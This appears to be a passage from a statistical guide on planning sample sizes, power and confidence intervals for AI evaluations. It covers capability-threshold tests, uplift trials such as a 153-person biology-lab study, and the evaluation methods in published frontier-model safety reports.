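| Half-width of 5 points | 308 | 5.0 points | 50% | −4.5 to +5.5 |
| 80% power against 5 points | 628 | 3.5 points | 80% | −3.0 to +4.0 |
| Half-width of 2.5 points | 1,230 | 2.5 points | 97.5% | −2.0 to +3.0 |
| Backdrop: interval 3 points wide | 3,415 | 1.5 points | over 99.9% | −1.0 to +2.0 |

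None of these results is significant, so an evaluator who reported only significance would write the same sentence under all four plans. David Eisner, a physiologist quoted by the University of Oxford, says that people frequently read such results as proof that nothing happened. The intervals, however, lead to different conclusions. The company can't exclude the 5-point gain that would make it switch if it uses 308 tasks, but it can with 628 or more, which gives it good grounds for keeping the old model.

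The 308-task plan achieved its intended half-width of 5 points. But if the models are equally good, an interval from 308 tasks will exclude a 5-point gain only half the time. (The chance of excluding δ when the true difference is zero equals the power against δ, because the distance between zero and δ is the same in either direction.) A power calculation would have shown the company this risk in advance. Morey and Lakens warn about this kind of failure.

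The 628-task plan avoids it, but its power figure is a poor summary of the result. Suppose the new model had instead scored 3.4 points higher, just short of significance. The evaluator could still truthfully report no significant difference and 80% power against a 5-point gain, but the interval would run from −0.1 to +6.9 points, so a worthwhile gain would remain quite possible. Unlike power, severity depends on the observed gain. For the claim that the true gain is less than 5 points, it is 0.99 after an observed gain of 0.5 points and about 0.81 after one of 3.4. So the company does best to choose the number of tasks by its power against a 5-point gain and to judge the result by the interval or by severity.

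The backdrop plan takes more than five times as many tasks as the 628-task plan. If the observed gain is near zero, the extra tasks add little, because 628 are already enough to rule out a gain worth switching for. They matter if the observed gain is 3.4 points. The interval would then run from 1.9 to 4.9, almost entirely inside the grey area, so the company would know that the decision was close, whereas with 628 tasks a 7-point improvement would still seem possible. Whether this is worth running 2,787 more tasks depends on what each task costs and how much the company would lose by choosing wrongly in the grey area.

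## Testing a model against a capability threshold

To test a model against a capability threshold, an evaluator compares its score with a fixed number, T. At T or above, the developer will add safeguards or hold back the release. T may be a solve rate, a harm rate or a measure of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task. The evaluator may wrongly clear a model whose true rate is T or higher, or impose safeguards that needlessly delay a model whose true rate is below T. What the evaluator assumes before the test determines which mistake a small sample makes more likely.

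### The starting assumption

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which stands unless the data reject it. The evaluator can take as the null hypothesis either that the model is at or above T or that it is below T. In guidance on judging environmental data, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2006) calls the first approach "proof of safety" and the second "proof of hazard". Its programmes use both. Inspectors of a former nuclear site assume that the remaining contamination exceeds the limit, and the owner has to show that it doesn't. Laboratories that test waste water assume that it is not toxic and look for evidence that it is.

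Suppose the threshold T is 50%, the model attempts 100 tasks, and the evaluator uses a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Under proof of safety, the evaluator clears the model only if it solves 41 tasks or fewer. Under proof of hazard, the evaluator imposes safeguards only if the model solves 59 or more. If the model solves between 42 and 58, neither test rejects its null hypothesis, so whether the model gets safeguards depends only on the starting assumption.

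Since α caps only the chance of wrongly rejecting the starting assumption, the chance of the other mistake depends on the sample size and on how far the model's true rate is from T:

| Approach | Mistake capped at 5% | Other mistake | Chance with 20 tasks | Chance with 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | Missing a danger | Needless delay of a model at 35% | 75% | 9% |
| Proof of hazard | Needless delay | Missing a model at 65% | 75% | 9% |

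Under proof of hazard, a developer that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to test as little as possible, because a small test will probably miss the danger. Under proof of safety, the same developer has a reason to pay for a larger test. That seems a good argument for proof of safety wherever the developer runs or funds the evaluation. (Clearing a model in this way is one half of an equivalence test, with T as the margin.)

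Recent methods for testing AI agents differ in their default assumption. *agent-risk* (2026), which assesses changes to agents, requires proof of safety. If every episode's chance of harm is at or above the limit, the test certifies the agent with probability at most α. *AgentAssay* (2026), which checks whether an update has made an agent worse, assumes that it has not. *E-valuator* (2025) tries to predict, while an agent is still working, whether it will fail. It caps the rate of false alarms, but users can swap the two hypotheses to cap the rate of missed failures instead.

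The user should at least make that choice before seeing the results. According to the EPA, some environmental programmes fix the hypotheses in advance by regulation or guidance, because any choice reflects a preference about which outcome is more acceptable when the evidence is weak. A developer that chose after seeing a score of 50 out of 100 could pick whichever conclusion it preferred.

### From a threshold to a number of tasks

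Under proof of safety, the evaluator has to plan for a model that deserves to pass. Call its true rate p₁, which is lower than T. As in a comparison of two models, the cut-off has to satisfy two conditions. It must lie z_α standard errors below T, where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided α of 5%, and z_β standard errors above p₁, where z_β is 1.28 for 90% power. The two standard errors differ because each depends on the true rate:

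T − z_α√(T(1 − T)/n) = p₁ + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = [z_α√(T(1 − T)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))]²/(T − p₁)²

For a threshold of 50% and a true rate of 35%, this is (0.822 + 0.611)²/0.15², or 92 tasks. Other true rates give:

| True solve rate | Distance from the threshold | Tasks for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 points | 50 |
| 35% | 15 points | 92 |
| 40% | 10 points | 211 |
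| 45% | 5 points | 853 |
| 48% | 2 points | 5,349 |
| 49% | 1 point | 21,406 |

The formula assumes independent tasks with one attempt each, and it approximates the number of solved tasks with a normal distribution. With 92 tasks, the cut-off is just above 38 solved tasks, but an exact calculation shows that a model with a true success rate of 50% solves 38 or fewer about 6% of the time. Keeping that probability below 5% would require lowering the cut-off to 37, which would give a power of about 88% against a true rate of 35%.

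### Models close to the threshold

As the true rate approaches T, the required number of tasks grows without limit. A model whose true rate is exactly T will pass 5% of the time, whether the evaluator uses 100 tasks or a million. This low pass rate is appropriate because the rule requires safeguards at T. But if T is 50%, a model at 49.9% will also usually fail any test the evaluator could afford, because the test can't reliably distinguish it from a model at 50%.

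*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) had the same problem when testing which action an AI agent should take to recover from a failure. When one action was far better than the others, the method nearly always certified it by 128 runs per action. When the margin was only 0.06, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs. This is partly because the method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that is cautious because it holds for any distribution of results between fixed limits. A more sensitive test would do better, but it would also fail as the margin approached zero.

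This matters less in practice if danger rises gradually with capability, because a model at 49.9% is then almost as dangerous as one at 50%, and safeguards are nearly as justified for it. The evaluator can choose a sample size for the highest true rate at which a needless delay would be a real loss. If that rate is 40%, 211 tasks are enough, but models between 40% and 50% will often get safeguards they don't strictly need.

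When a model narrowly fails to pass, the developer may want to add more tasks. The EPA's guidance allows the reviewer to collect more data if the data do not reject the starting assumption and the test was too weak. But an evaluator who keeps testing until the model passes raises the chance of missing a danger. For a model at exactly 50%, testing at the 0.05 level after 100 tasks, and again after another 100 if it fails, raises the chance of passing from 5% to about 8%.

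A sequential test avoids this by setting the stopping rules in advance. In the version that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when it crosses an upper or a lower limit. The ratio measures how much better one hypothesis explains the results than the other. *AgentAssay* gives an example in which an agent should pass 90% of trials and the evaluator wants to detect a drop to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of a miss. A fixed test takes about 109 trials by its formula. *AgentAssay* reports that a sequential test takes about 52 on average if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse, but the second figure is too low. Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases, which is still half as many trials as the fixed test. The agent passes only when the evidence that it is fine is strong enough, so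 stopping early for lack of money doesn't count as a pass, even though the method starts from the assumption that the agent is fine.

### The same test as an interval

To run the proof-of-safety test with an interval, an evaluator imposes safeguards unless the interval's upper bound is below T. A one-sided α of 5% calls for the upper end of a 90% confidence interval. The true rate falls below such an interval about 5% of the time, but that error can't cause a model at or above T to pass. With the Wilson method, a model that solves 41 of 100 tasks has an upper bound of 49.2% and passes, while one that solves 42 has an upper bound of 50.2% and does not. These results match the earlier ones because the Wilson interval consists of the true rates that the test would not reject. Using the upper end of a 95% interval instead lowers α to 2.5%, but raises the number of tasks needed to pass a model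 with a true rate of 35% with 90% power from 92 to 113.

*READY or Not* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to decisions about deploying AI agents in businesses. In a test on clinical cases, it computes a one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate from 375 cases that were not used to set up the system. The bound covers only the cases that the system handles itself. For cases passed to a human reviewer, the calculation assumes a success rate. If that assumption is wrong, the system could look safer than it is, and adding more cases would not correct the error.

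Planning the interval version for a standard width, without regard to T, can waste most of the tasks or leave the decision open. For example, a half-width of 10 points takes 97 tasks. If the threshold is 50% and the model's true rate is 20%, the evaluator needs only 20. If the true rate is 42%, the evaluator needs 331, and with 97 the model will pass only about half the time. Morey, whom Lakens cites, saw this problem in planning by width.

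### What each mistake costs

The usual 5% significance level and 90% power are not necessarily right for testing a dangerous capability. Kaur derives a rule from the losses that each kind of mistake would cause. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. The developer should release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous, given the data, are no higher than 1/L.

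Suppose the evaluator considers it equally likely, before testing, that the model's true rate is 50% or 35%. After the model solves k of 92 tasks, the odds that it is the more capable kind are (0.5/0.35)^k × (0.5/0.65)^(92 − k). Setting this equal to 1/L gives the cut-off:

| Cost of a missed danger ÷ cost of a needless delay | Clear the model if it solves at most | Chance of missing a model at 50% | Chance of delaying a model at 35% |
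|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 of 92 | 6% | 8% |
| 20 | 34 of 92 | 0.8% | 31% |
| 100 | 31 of 92 | 0.1% | 56% |

The standard plan produced the cut-off of 38, so an evaluator who adopts 5% and 90% by habit is, in this example, treating a missed danger as about as bad as a needless delay. Few developers would consider the two about equally bad for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

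With a ratio of 100, an evaluator restricted to 92 tasks will delay the safe model more than half the time. With about 207 tasks, a little more than twice as many, the evaluator can keep the chance of a needless delay at 10% and reduce the chance of a miss to 0.1%, a fiftieth of what it was under the standard plan.

The ratio and the odds before testing are both hard to estimate, but a developer can often tell which mistake is less serious. Once safeguards exist, extending them to another model may cost less than running a test large enough to show that the model doesn't need them. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2026 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, treating it as having the capabilities of the company's CB-1 level.

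### When the threshold is a rare harm

If T is a harm rate of 1%, the numbers are much larger, and they depend heavily on whether the evaluator compares two models or tests one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided one. None of the eight public test suites Kaur examined is close to that size. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has 23% power, and the largest suite, with 2,100, has 59%. If the harm rate is 8%, half of the suites are large enough to detect a halving.

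An evaluator can show that a model's harm rate is below 1% with as few as 299 prompts, if none of them produces a harmful output. But allowing no harmful outputs limits only the chance of passing a model whose harm rate is 1% or higher. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5% would still fail this test 78% of the time. Passing that model with 80% power takes about 1,990 prompts by the one-sample formula, and the evaluator can allow up to 12 harmful outputs. This is still only slightly more than half the number of prompts each model needs in the comparison, because the 1% threshold has no sampling error.

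Kaur's figures that weigh an unsafe release against a delay have the same weakness. For a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, Kaur requires at least 915 prompts without a harmful output. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, the figure is 92,097. These figures are correct for how long a run without harmful outputs must be to justify release. But a model at the acceptable rate of 0.5% would complete 915 prompts without a harmful output only about 1% of the time. If used to decide releases, the rule would delay nearly every model it was meant to pass, except those much safer than required.

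All these figures assume the prompts are approximately independent. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, which makes the results clustered. With families of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9, and the requirement rises from 3,679 prompts per model to about 7,000. The increase is smaller for a clean run. The requirement rises from 299 prompts to about 430 if each family has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is the model Kaur recommends for clustered prompts.

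Kaur also warns against counting each prompt as a trial when experts attack a model by hand. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out one trial. However, one such campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if it reliably separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response, on a benchmark that distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. To estimate the 90% figure, an evaluator would have to repeat the campaign against a model already known to be dangerous, and almost no laboratory reports having done this.

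### Thresholds in published evaluations

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified to check whether the model could do software tasks that take an engineer several hours. The threshold was an average of more than 50% over ten trials. The model solved 21.24 problems on average, or 47.2%, and Anthropic reported it as below the threshold, without giving an interval. (Ten whole-number results cannot average 21.24. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic says that it ran 30 trials of every evaluation.)

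If difficulty is spread evenly, as in Miller's example, the one-sided 95% upper bound for problems of this kind is about 55% with either ten or 30 trials, so the model would not have passed under a rule that requires proof of safety. For these 45 problems alone, the bound is about 50.4% with ten trials and 49.0% with 30, so whether the model passes depends on which number of trials is right. A test would need about 2,700 problems, with one attempt each, to have a 90% chance of passing a model whose true rate is 47.2%. Little depended on this result, because Anthropic had already met the security standard that goes with the threshold.

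On another set of tasks, which resemble the work of its own researchers, Anthropic set a deliberately low threshold of 0.6, confident that a model scoring below it could not replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124, again reported without a confidence interval. A low threshold leaves a margin for sampling error. It also allows for doubts about whether the tasks represent the job, which a confidence interval doesn't cover. But it can only rule out the capability in models well below the dangerous level, and Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone" where ruling it out cleanly was difficult.

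Google's policy, as worded, comes close to requiring proof of safety. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that if the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level, it will treat the model as if it has. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to give early warning. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, which put it above the alert threshold, but none of 13 more realistic ones, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level. The model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needed only one success, so its score depends partly on the number of attempts. Extra attempts do not increase the number of challenges, so the sample size for a claim about such attacks in general is still 13. Zero out of 13 is compatible with a model that could solve a fifth of similar challenges. Google gives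 no interval for these counts and relies on experts to review the results.

Google gives 95% intervals for Gemini 3 Pro's scores on five machine-learning research tasks. It computed them by resampling 24 runs, so they reflect random variation between runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. The intervals support the conclusion that the model was well below the alert threshold on these five tasks, but whether it would also be well below it on similar tasks is a matter of judgement.

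METR used an upper bound in its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Based on 170 tasks, it estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the time horizon of OpenAI's models six months ahead, with a 97.5th percentile of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing, and concluded that those risks were low. This projection assumes that progress continues on trend, and METR said it could not rule out a sudden jump.

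The same rule could not have cleared Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later, because its interval reached 66 hours even before any projection.

Errors that affect every task in the same direction are a particular problem for threshold tests. The EPA notes that bias is a greater concern when comparing data with a fixed standard than when comparing two populations, where it tends to cancel. For example, when METR excluded seven apparently faulty tasks from its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's horizon rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed, but both moved closer to any fixed threshold above them.

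METR had looked for faults only in failed runs, so its correction was likely to make the model look more capable, which errs on the side of caution. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey on Opus 4.6 was likely to make the model look less capable. Five of the 16 employees surveyed at first said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could within three months. Anthropic contacted all five, found that they had misjudged the threshold or changed their minds, and reported the result as 0 of 16. The five may well have been wrong the first time, but Anthropic describes no similar check on the 11 whose answers favoured clearing the model. Surveying more employees in the same way would not have corrected this imbalance.

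## A power calculation in practice: a trial of AI help in the laboratory

Some capability thresholds concern how much a model helps people do something dangerous. A benchmark can't measure this help, known as uplift, because uplift also depends on what people can do without the model and how well they use it. Evaluators measure it by giving a model to some participants and not to others, then comparing how many succeed. The sample size is the number of participants, and each participant costs far more than a test question.

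In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that used low-risk materials to stand in for the steps of building a virus. It randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet (the AI group) and 76 to use the internet alone (the internet group). The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million.

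### Where 75 people per group came from

Hong and colleagues built their plan from an assumed success rate for each core task. For the internet group these were 53%, 58.5% and 42%. If the tasks were independent, 13.0% of people would complete all three. But the plan assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success at the two tasks that involve growing cells, which raises the chance of completing both from 22% to 32%. Multiplying by 58.5% gives 18.8%. For the AI group, the plan used 40.4%. (The same arithmetic actually gives 39.4%, which would have raised the requirement from 75 people per group to 82.)

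The sample-size formula resembles the one for a threshold, except that both groups now have sampling error. With p₁ and p₂ as the two success rates and p̄ as their average, the number of people per group is:

n = [z_α√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]²/(p₂ − p₁)²

For a one-sided test at the 0.05 level with 90% power, this is (1.062 + 0.804)²/0.216², or 74.6, which matches the 75 in the plan.

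The team aimed to recruit 160 people rather than 150, to allow for dropouts. Recruiting extra people works if the analysis excludes dropouts, but this analysis counted them as failures, which lowers the success rate in both groups. In total, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions. If the assumed success rates were meant for people who finished the trial, a dropout rate that high raises the required sample size to about 96 per group.

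The plan also assumed a z-test, which relies on the bell curve. Because so few people succeeded, the team switched to Fisher's exact test before learning who was in which group. This was the right choice, but Fisher's test makes significance harder to reach. Under the original assumptions, reaching 90% power with it would have taken about 84 people per group, so the power of the planned sample was closer to 87%.

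### How the assumptions failed

These are small errors compared with the one in the success rates:

| Core task | Assumed, internet | Assumed, AI | Observed, internet | Observed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planned success rate was close for cell culture in the internet group, but more than three times too high for the other two tasks. A main outcome that requires success at every task is especially sensitive to such errors, because they multiply. Here, the correlation between tasks reduced their effect. All 153 participants started together, so the team couldn't recruit more people when success turned out to be rare.

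Better forecasts might have helped. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Hong and colleagues mention these forecasts just before the requirement of 75 per group, but that number follows only from their own assumptions. The forecasts would have required many more people:

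| Source of the assumption | Internet | AI | People per group for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 388 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 118 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 281 |
| Observed internet rate, with the odds doubled | 6.6% | 12.3% | 440 |

The team couldn't have used these forecasts, because it first approached the forecasters in August 2025, when the trial was almost over. But asking earlier would have been cheap, and the spread from 118 to 388 would have been enough to show how little the team could trust the calculation. The superforecasters came closest to the actual baseline, though even they expected the models to double it.

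The last row of the table uses odds, which are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The internet group's odds were 5 to 71. Doubling them gives 10 to 71, a success rate of 12.3%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed baseline, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. They used data from the trial, but the calculation isn't circular, because they specified the effect instead of using the observed one. These figures look too high for Fisher's test. Adding up the probabilities of all the results that would be significant under that test gives about 23% power for a doubling and 58% for a tripling.

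The plan had also assumed that the odds of success would nearly triple. Because success was rarer than expected, the trial would have failed to detect an increase of about that size roughly two times in five.

### The same result in points and as a ratio

Hong and colleagues call their trial underpowered, but the interval for the difference between the groups' success rates was narrower than their plan implied. The observed rates give a half-width of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 14 for the planned rates.

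| Measure | Expected under the plan | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, AI minus internet | +21.6 points (7.6 to 35.6) | −1.4 points (−8.8 to +6.1) |
| Ratio, AI ÷ internet | 2.15 (1.25 to 3.7) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Upper ÷ lower end of the ratio's interval | 3.0 | 11 |

With so few successes, a difference interval built from the two Wilson intervals is safer. It runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, which still excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points and the forecasters' 15. But the interval for the ratio includes both the planned 2.15 and the forecasters' 2.25 (27 ÷ 12). So the trial looks informative about the difference in percentage points but almost useless for judging whether the models doubled the chance of success.

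The two scales lead to different conclusions because rare success affects their standard errors in opposite ways. The standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), which shrinks as success becomes rarer. Intervals for a ratio are usually computed from its logarithm, whose standard error is approximately √((1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)). This grows as success becomes rarer, because the number of successes, np, is in the denominator. When nearly everyone fails, it is close to √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups. Here a and b are 4 and 5, so the precision of the ratio depends almost entirely on nine people. Two more successes in the AI group would have moved the difference by only 2.6 percentage points but raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that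 one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

The scale matters just as much at the planning stage. If the team had known that the baseline was 6.6%, detecting the planned gain of 21.6 percentage points with 90% power would have required only 51 people per group, fewer than the trial had. Detecting the planned ratio of 2.15 would have required 277 per group. Whether the low baseline left the trial too small therefore depends on which the team expected to stay constant, the gain in percentage points or the ratio.

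Percentage points are the natural scale for counting extra successes. The upper end of the interval corresponds to about 69 more successes if 1,000 similar people attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. But participants received a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether they could set one up or obtain materials. If only one novice in 1,000 could succeed outside the trial, a limit of seven points would not be reassuring. A ratio may carry over better to that setting, although nobody has shown that it does. A trial whose results feed into a risk estimate should therefore report both the difference in percentage points and the ratio, and its planners should check the power for both.

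The trial was large enough to inform decisions that depend on large gains. The METR post gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would matter, now that the trial has measured a baseline. A repeat of the same size would have roughly 80% power to detect that uplift. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about an even larger gain, with 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without. That result would have raised the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%. A repeat of the trial would detect a gain that large about 95% of the time.

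The limit of seven points applies only to mid-2025 models as these participants used them. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that those models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models could therefore find more uplift, which adding participants in 2025 would not have revealed.

### What pooling the tasks adds

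Only nine people completed all three core tasks, but many more completed at least one. After seeing how rare full success was, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model to the results of all five tasks, three core and two others. The model estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards a common average, so tasks with many successes help estimate the effect on tasks with few.

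For completing all three core tasks, the statistical model estimates a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) The paper's abstract instead gives an estimate of how much the AI models would help with a new task of the same general kind, which is 1.42 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The direct interval for the main outcome has the same upper end, but only by coincidence.

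Pooling changes the best estimate for the main outcome from slight harm to modest help, and gives a 78% probability that the models helped. It also makes the interval much narrower, with an upper end 3.4 times the lower end, compared with 11 times in the direct comparison. The interval is narrower partly because pooling uses more data and partly because it assumes that AI help has similar effects across tasks. That assumption is open to doubt, since the AI group did better at cell culture and slightly worse at DNA assembly. The team also chose the statistical model after the trial, by comparing four candidates. The other three gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks.

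I would treat this as a reason to expect modest uplift in a repeat, and as weak evidence that it occurred in 2025.

Active Site gives the model's range, 0.69 to 2.4, right after the raw success rates of 5% and 7%, so a reader could easily mistake it for the interval for the direct comparison.

The paper also divides the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted all the steps and had to pass the earlier ones to reach the later ones. The paper's analysis accounts for this by recording how far each participant got in each task. It estimates the probability that the models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This measure uses information from people who never finish a task, so it is a good choice of outcome when planners expect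 few to succeed.

### Most other uplift studies were smaller

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public results from uplift studies on harmful tasks. Four give no sample size. Three others had 8, 10 and 25 participants per condition, and one had four to six teams per condition. The remaining study had 62 participants, each of whom worked both with and without a model.

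Suppose a study of this kind records only success or failure, and nobody succeeds without the model. With eight people per group, a one-sided Fisher's test is significant only if at least four of the eight people with the model succeed. With 25 per group, at least five must succeed, or 20%. In a trial the size of Active Site's, five successes are also enough, but they make up only 6% of the group. Most of the smaller studies graded their participants' work on a scale, which gives more information per person. Even so, a study with eight people per group has 80% power only for differences of at least 1.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.4 for the Active Site trial.

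Readers can therefore learn little from non-significant results in such studies. In one set of Anthropic results, participants who drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.7 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4. Only the Opus 4 result was significant. Without the sample size, a reader can't tell whether the Sonnet 4 result fell short because the model was weaker or because there were too few participants.

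Larger studies have started to appear. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, which ended in January 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Ten of the 57 did all the written and multiple-choice problems, each working sometimes with models and sometimes without. A claim about novices in general based on those problems therefore has a sample size of ten, however many questions those ten answered.

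The choice of scale matters here too. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, which sounds smaller than a fourfold improvement. But on either scale, the uplift is far larger than the laboratory trial found with models from the same period.

### Should uplift studies aim for 95% power?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend planning for at least 95% power, at the 0.05 significance level, to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, such as a ratio of 5 between performance with and without AI.

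Their premise supports going further than the rule they propose, because a test at the 0.05 level with 95% power treats false alarms and misses as equally serious. Reversing Cohen's convention would mean accepting a 20% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss. For a one-sided test, this takes about as many participants as the usual 5% and 20%, so evaluators could reduce the risk of a miss without recruiting more people.

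Planning for a ratio of 5 is harder to defend. The number of people it requires depends almost entirely on the baseline:

| Success without AI | Success with AI, at a ratio of 5 | People per group (95% power, two-sided test) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | about 4,860 |
| 1% | 5% | 470 |
| 5% | 25% | 80 |
| 10% | 50% | 32 |
| Above 20% | Impossible | None |

If more than a fifth of people succeed unaided, no model can produce a ratio of 5, even if everyone who uses it succeeds. A ratio of 5 is also higher than the 2.5 found in Anthropic's trials with Claude Opus 4, and those trials contributed to stricter safeguards for that model, according to Zhang and colleagues. Detecting a ratio of 2 at the Active Site baseline with 95% power requires about 530 people per group.

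At the other extreme, the ratio is infinite when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model gives people a completely new ability, but a small study can easily produce an infinite ratio by chance. If none of eight unaided people succeeds, the Wilson interval for their true success rate still extends up to 32%.

Planning for 95% power would not have made the Active Site trial large enough either. Under the original assumptions, it would have raised the required sample from 75 people per group to 94, but at the observed baseline, detecting a doubling of the odds with even 90% power required 440 per group. Planners would gain more by calculating the sample size for several plausible baselines and recruiting enough people for one of the less favourable ones.

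The recommendation to follow non-significant results with an equivalence test is sound. The null hypothesis in the Active Site trial was "no uplift", so, as with proof of hazard, a small sample made a reassuring result more likely. An equivalence test reverses this, because a small sample makes it harder to show that any uplift is negligible. For safety, only the upper limit on uplift needs testing, since the concern is whether the model makes novices more capable.

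Whether the trial passes such a test depends on the margin. The upper end of the 90% interval for the difference is about +5.4 points, which rules out an uplift of 10 points but not one of 5. On the ratio scale, the trial rules out a fivefold increase but not a doubling. Nobody set a margin in advance, so readers can choose one that gives the answer they prefer.

Setting the margin beforehand would also have shown how large the trial needed to be. If the models make no difference and 6.6% of people succeed either way, a trial with 47 people per group has a 90% chance of ruling out a gain of 15 percentage points. Ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes about 500.

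## When the budget fixes the number

The Active Site team started from a target number of participants. Many evaluations of the most capable models start from a budget instead, and the sample size is whatever that budget allows.

A shortage of tasks can limit the sample size. METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and one suite in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, has just 22 hacking challenges. Time and computing power can also be short. *Optimal stopping*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests models before and after release, reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while rapid releases leave less time to run them. In November 2026 the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra over four days. When an evaluation needs human participants, few people have both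 the right background and weeks to spare, and some uplift studies have had only eight or ten participants per group.

A tight budget can also force a choice between longer runs and more runs. When the AI Security Institute tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, three of the models averaged 15 runs each with a limit of 10 million tokens, but only five with a limit of 100 million. If every run fails, the Wilson upper limit on the success rate is 20% after 15 runs and 43% after five. The shorter runs can still be the worse choice. The institute has found that restricted token budgets make models look less capable than they are, so more short runs can give a more precise estimate of a success rate that understates what the model can do.

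Because every study has a limited budget, Lakens accepts that as a reason for choosing a sample size. But the evaluator still has to explain why that many observations are worth collecting, and Lakens lists five questions to answer. Will anyone later pool the data with similar studies? Will someone make a decision regardless of how much data there is? How large must an observed effect be to be statistically significant? How wide will the confidence interval be? Which true effects does the study have a good chance of detecting?

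### Forty tasks and a choice between two models

A company is choosing between two models from different developers. It has 40 tasks to test them on and no prospect of getting more. Each model attempts every task once, and the company expects their results to differ on 12 of the tasks (30%).

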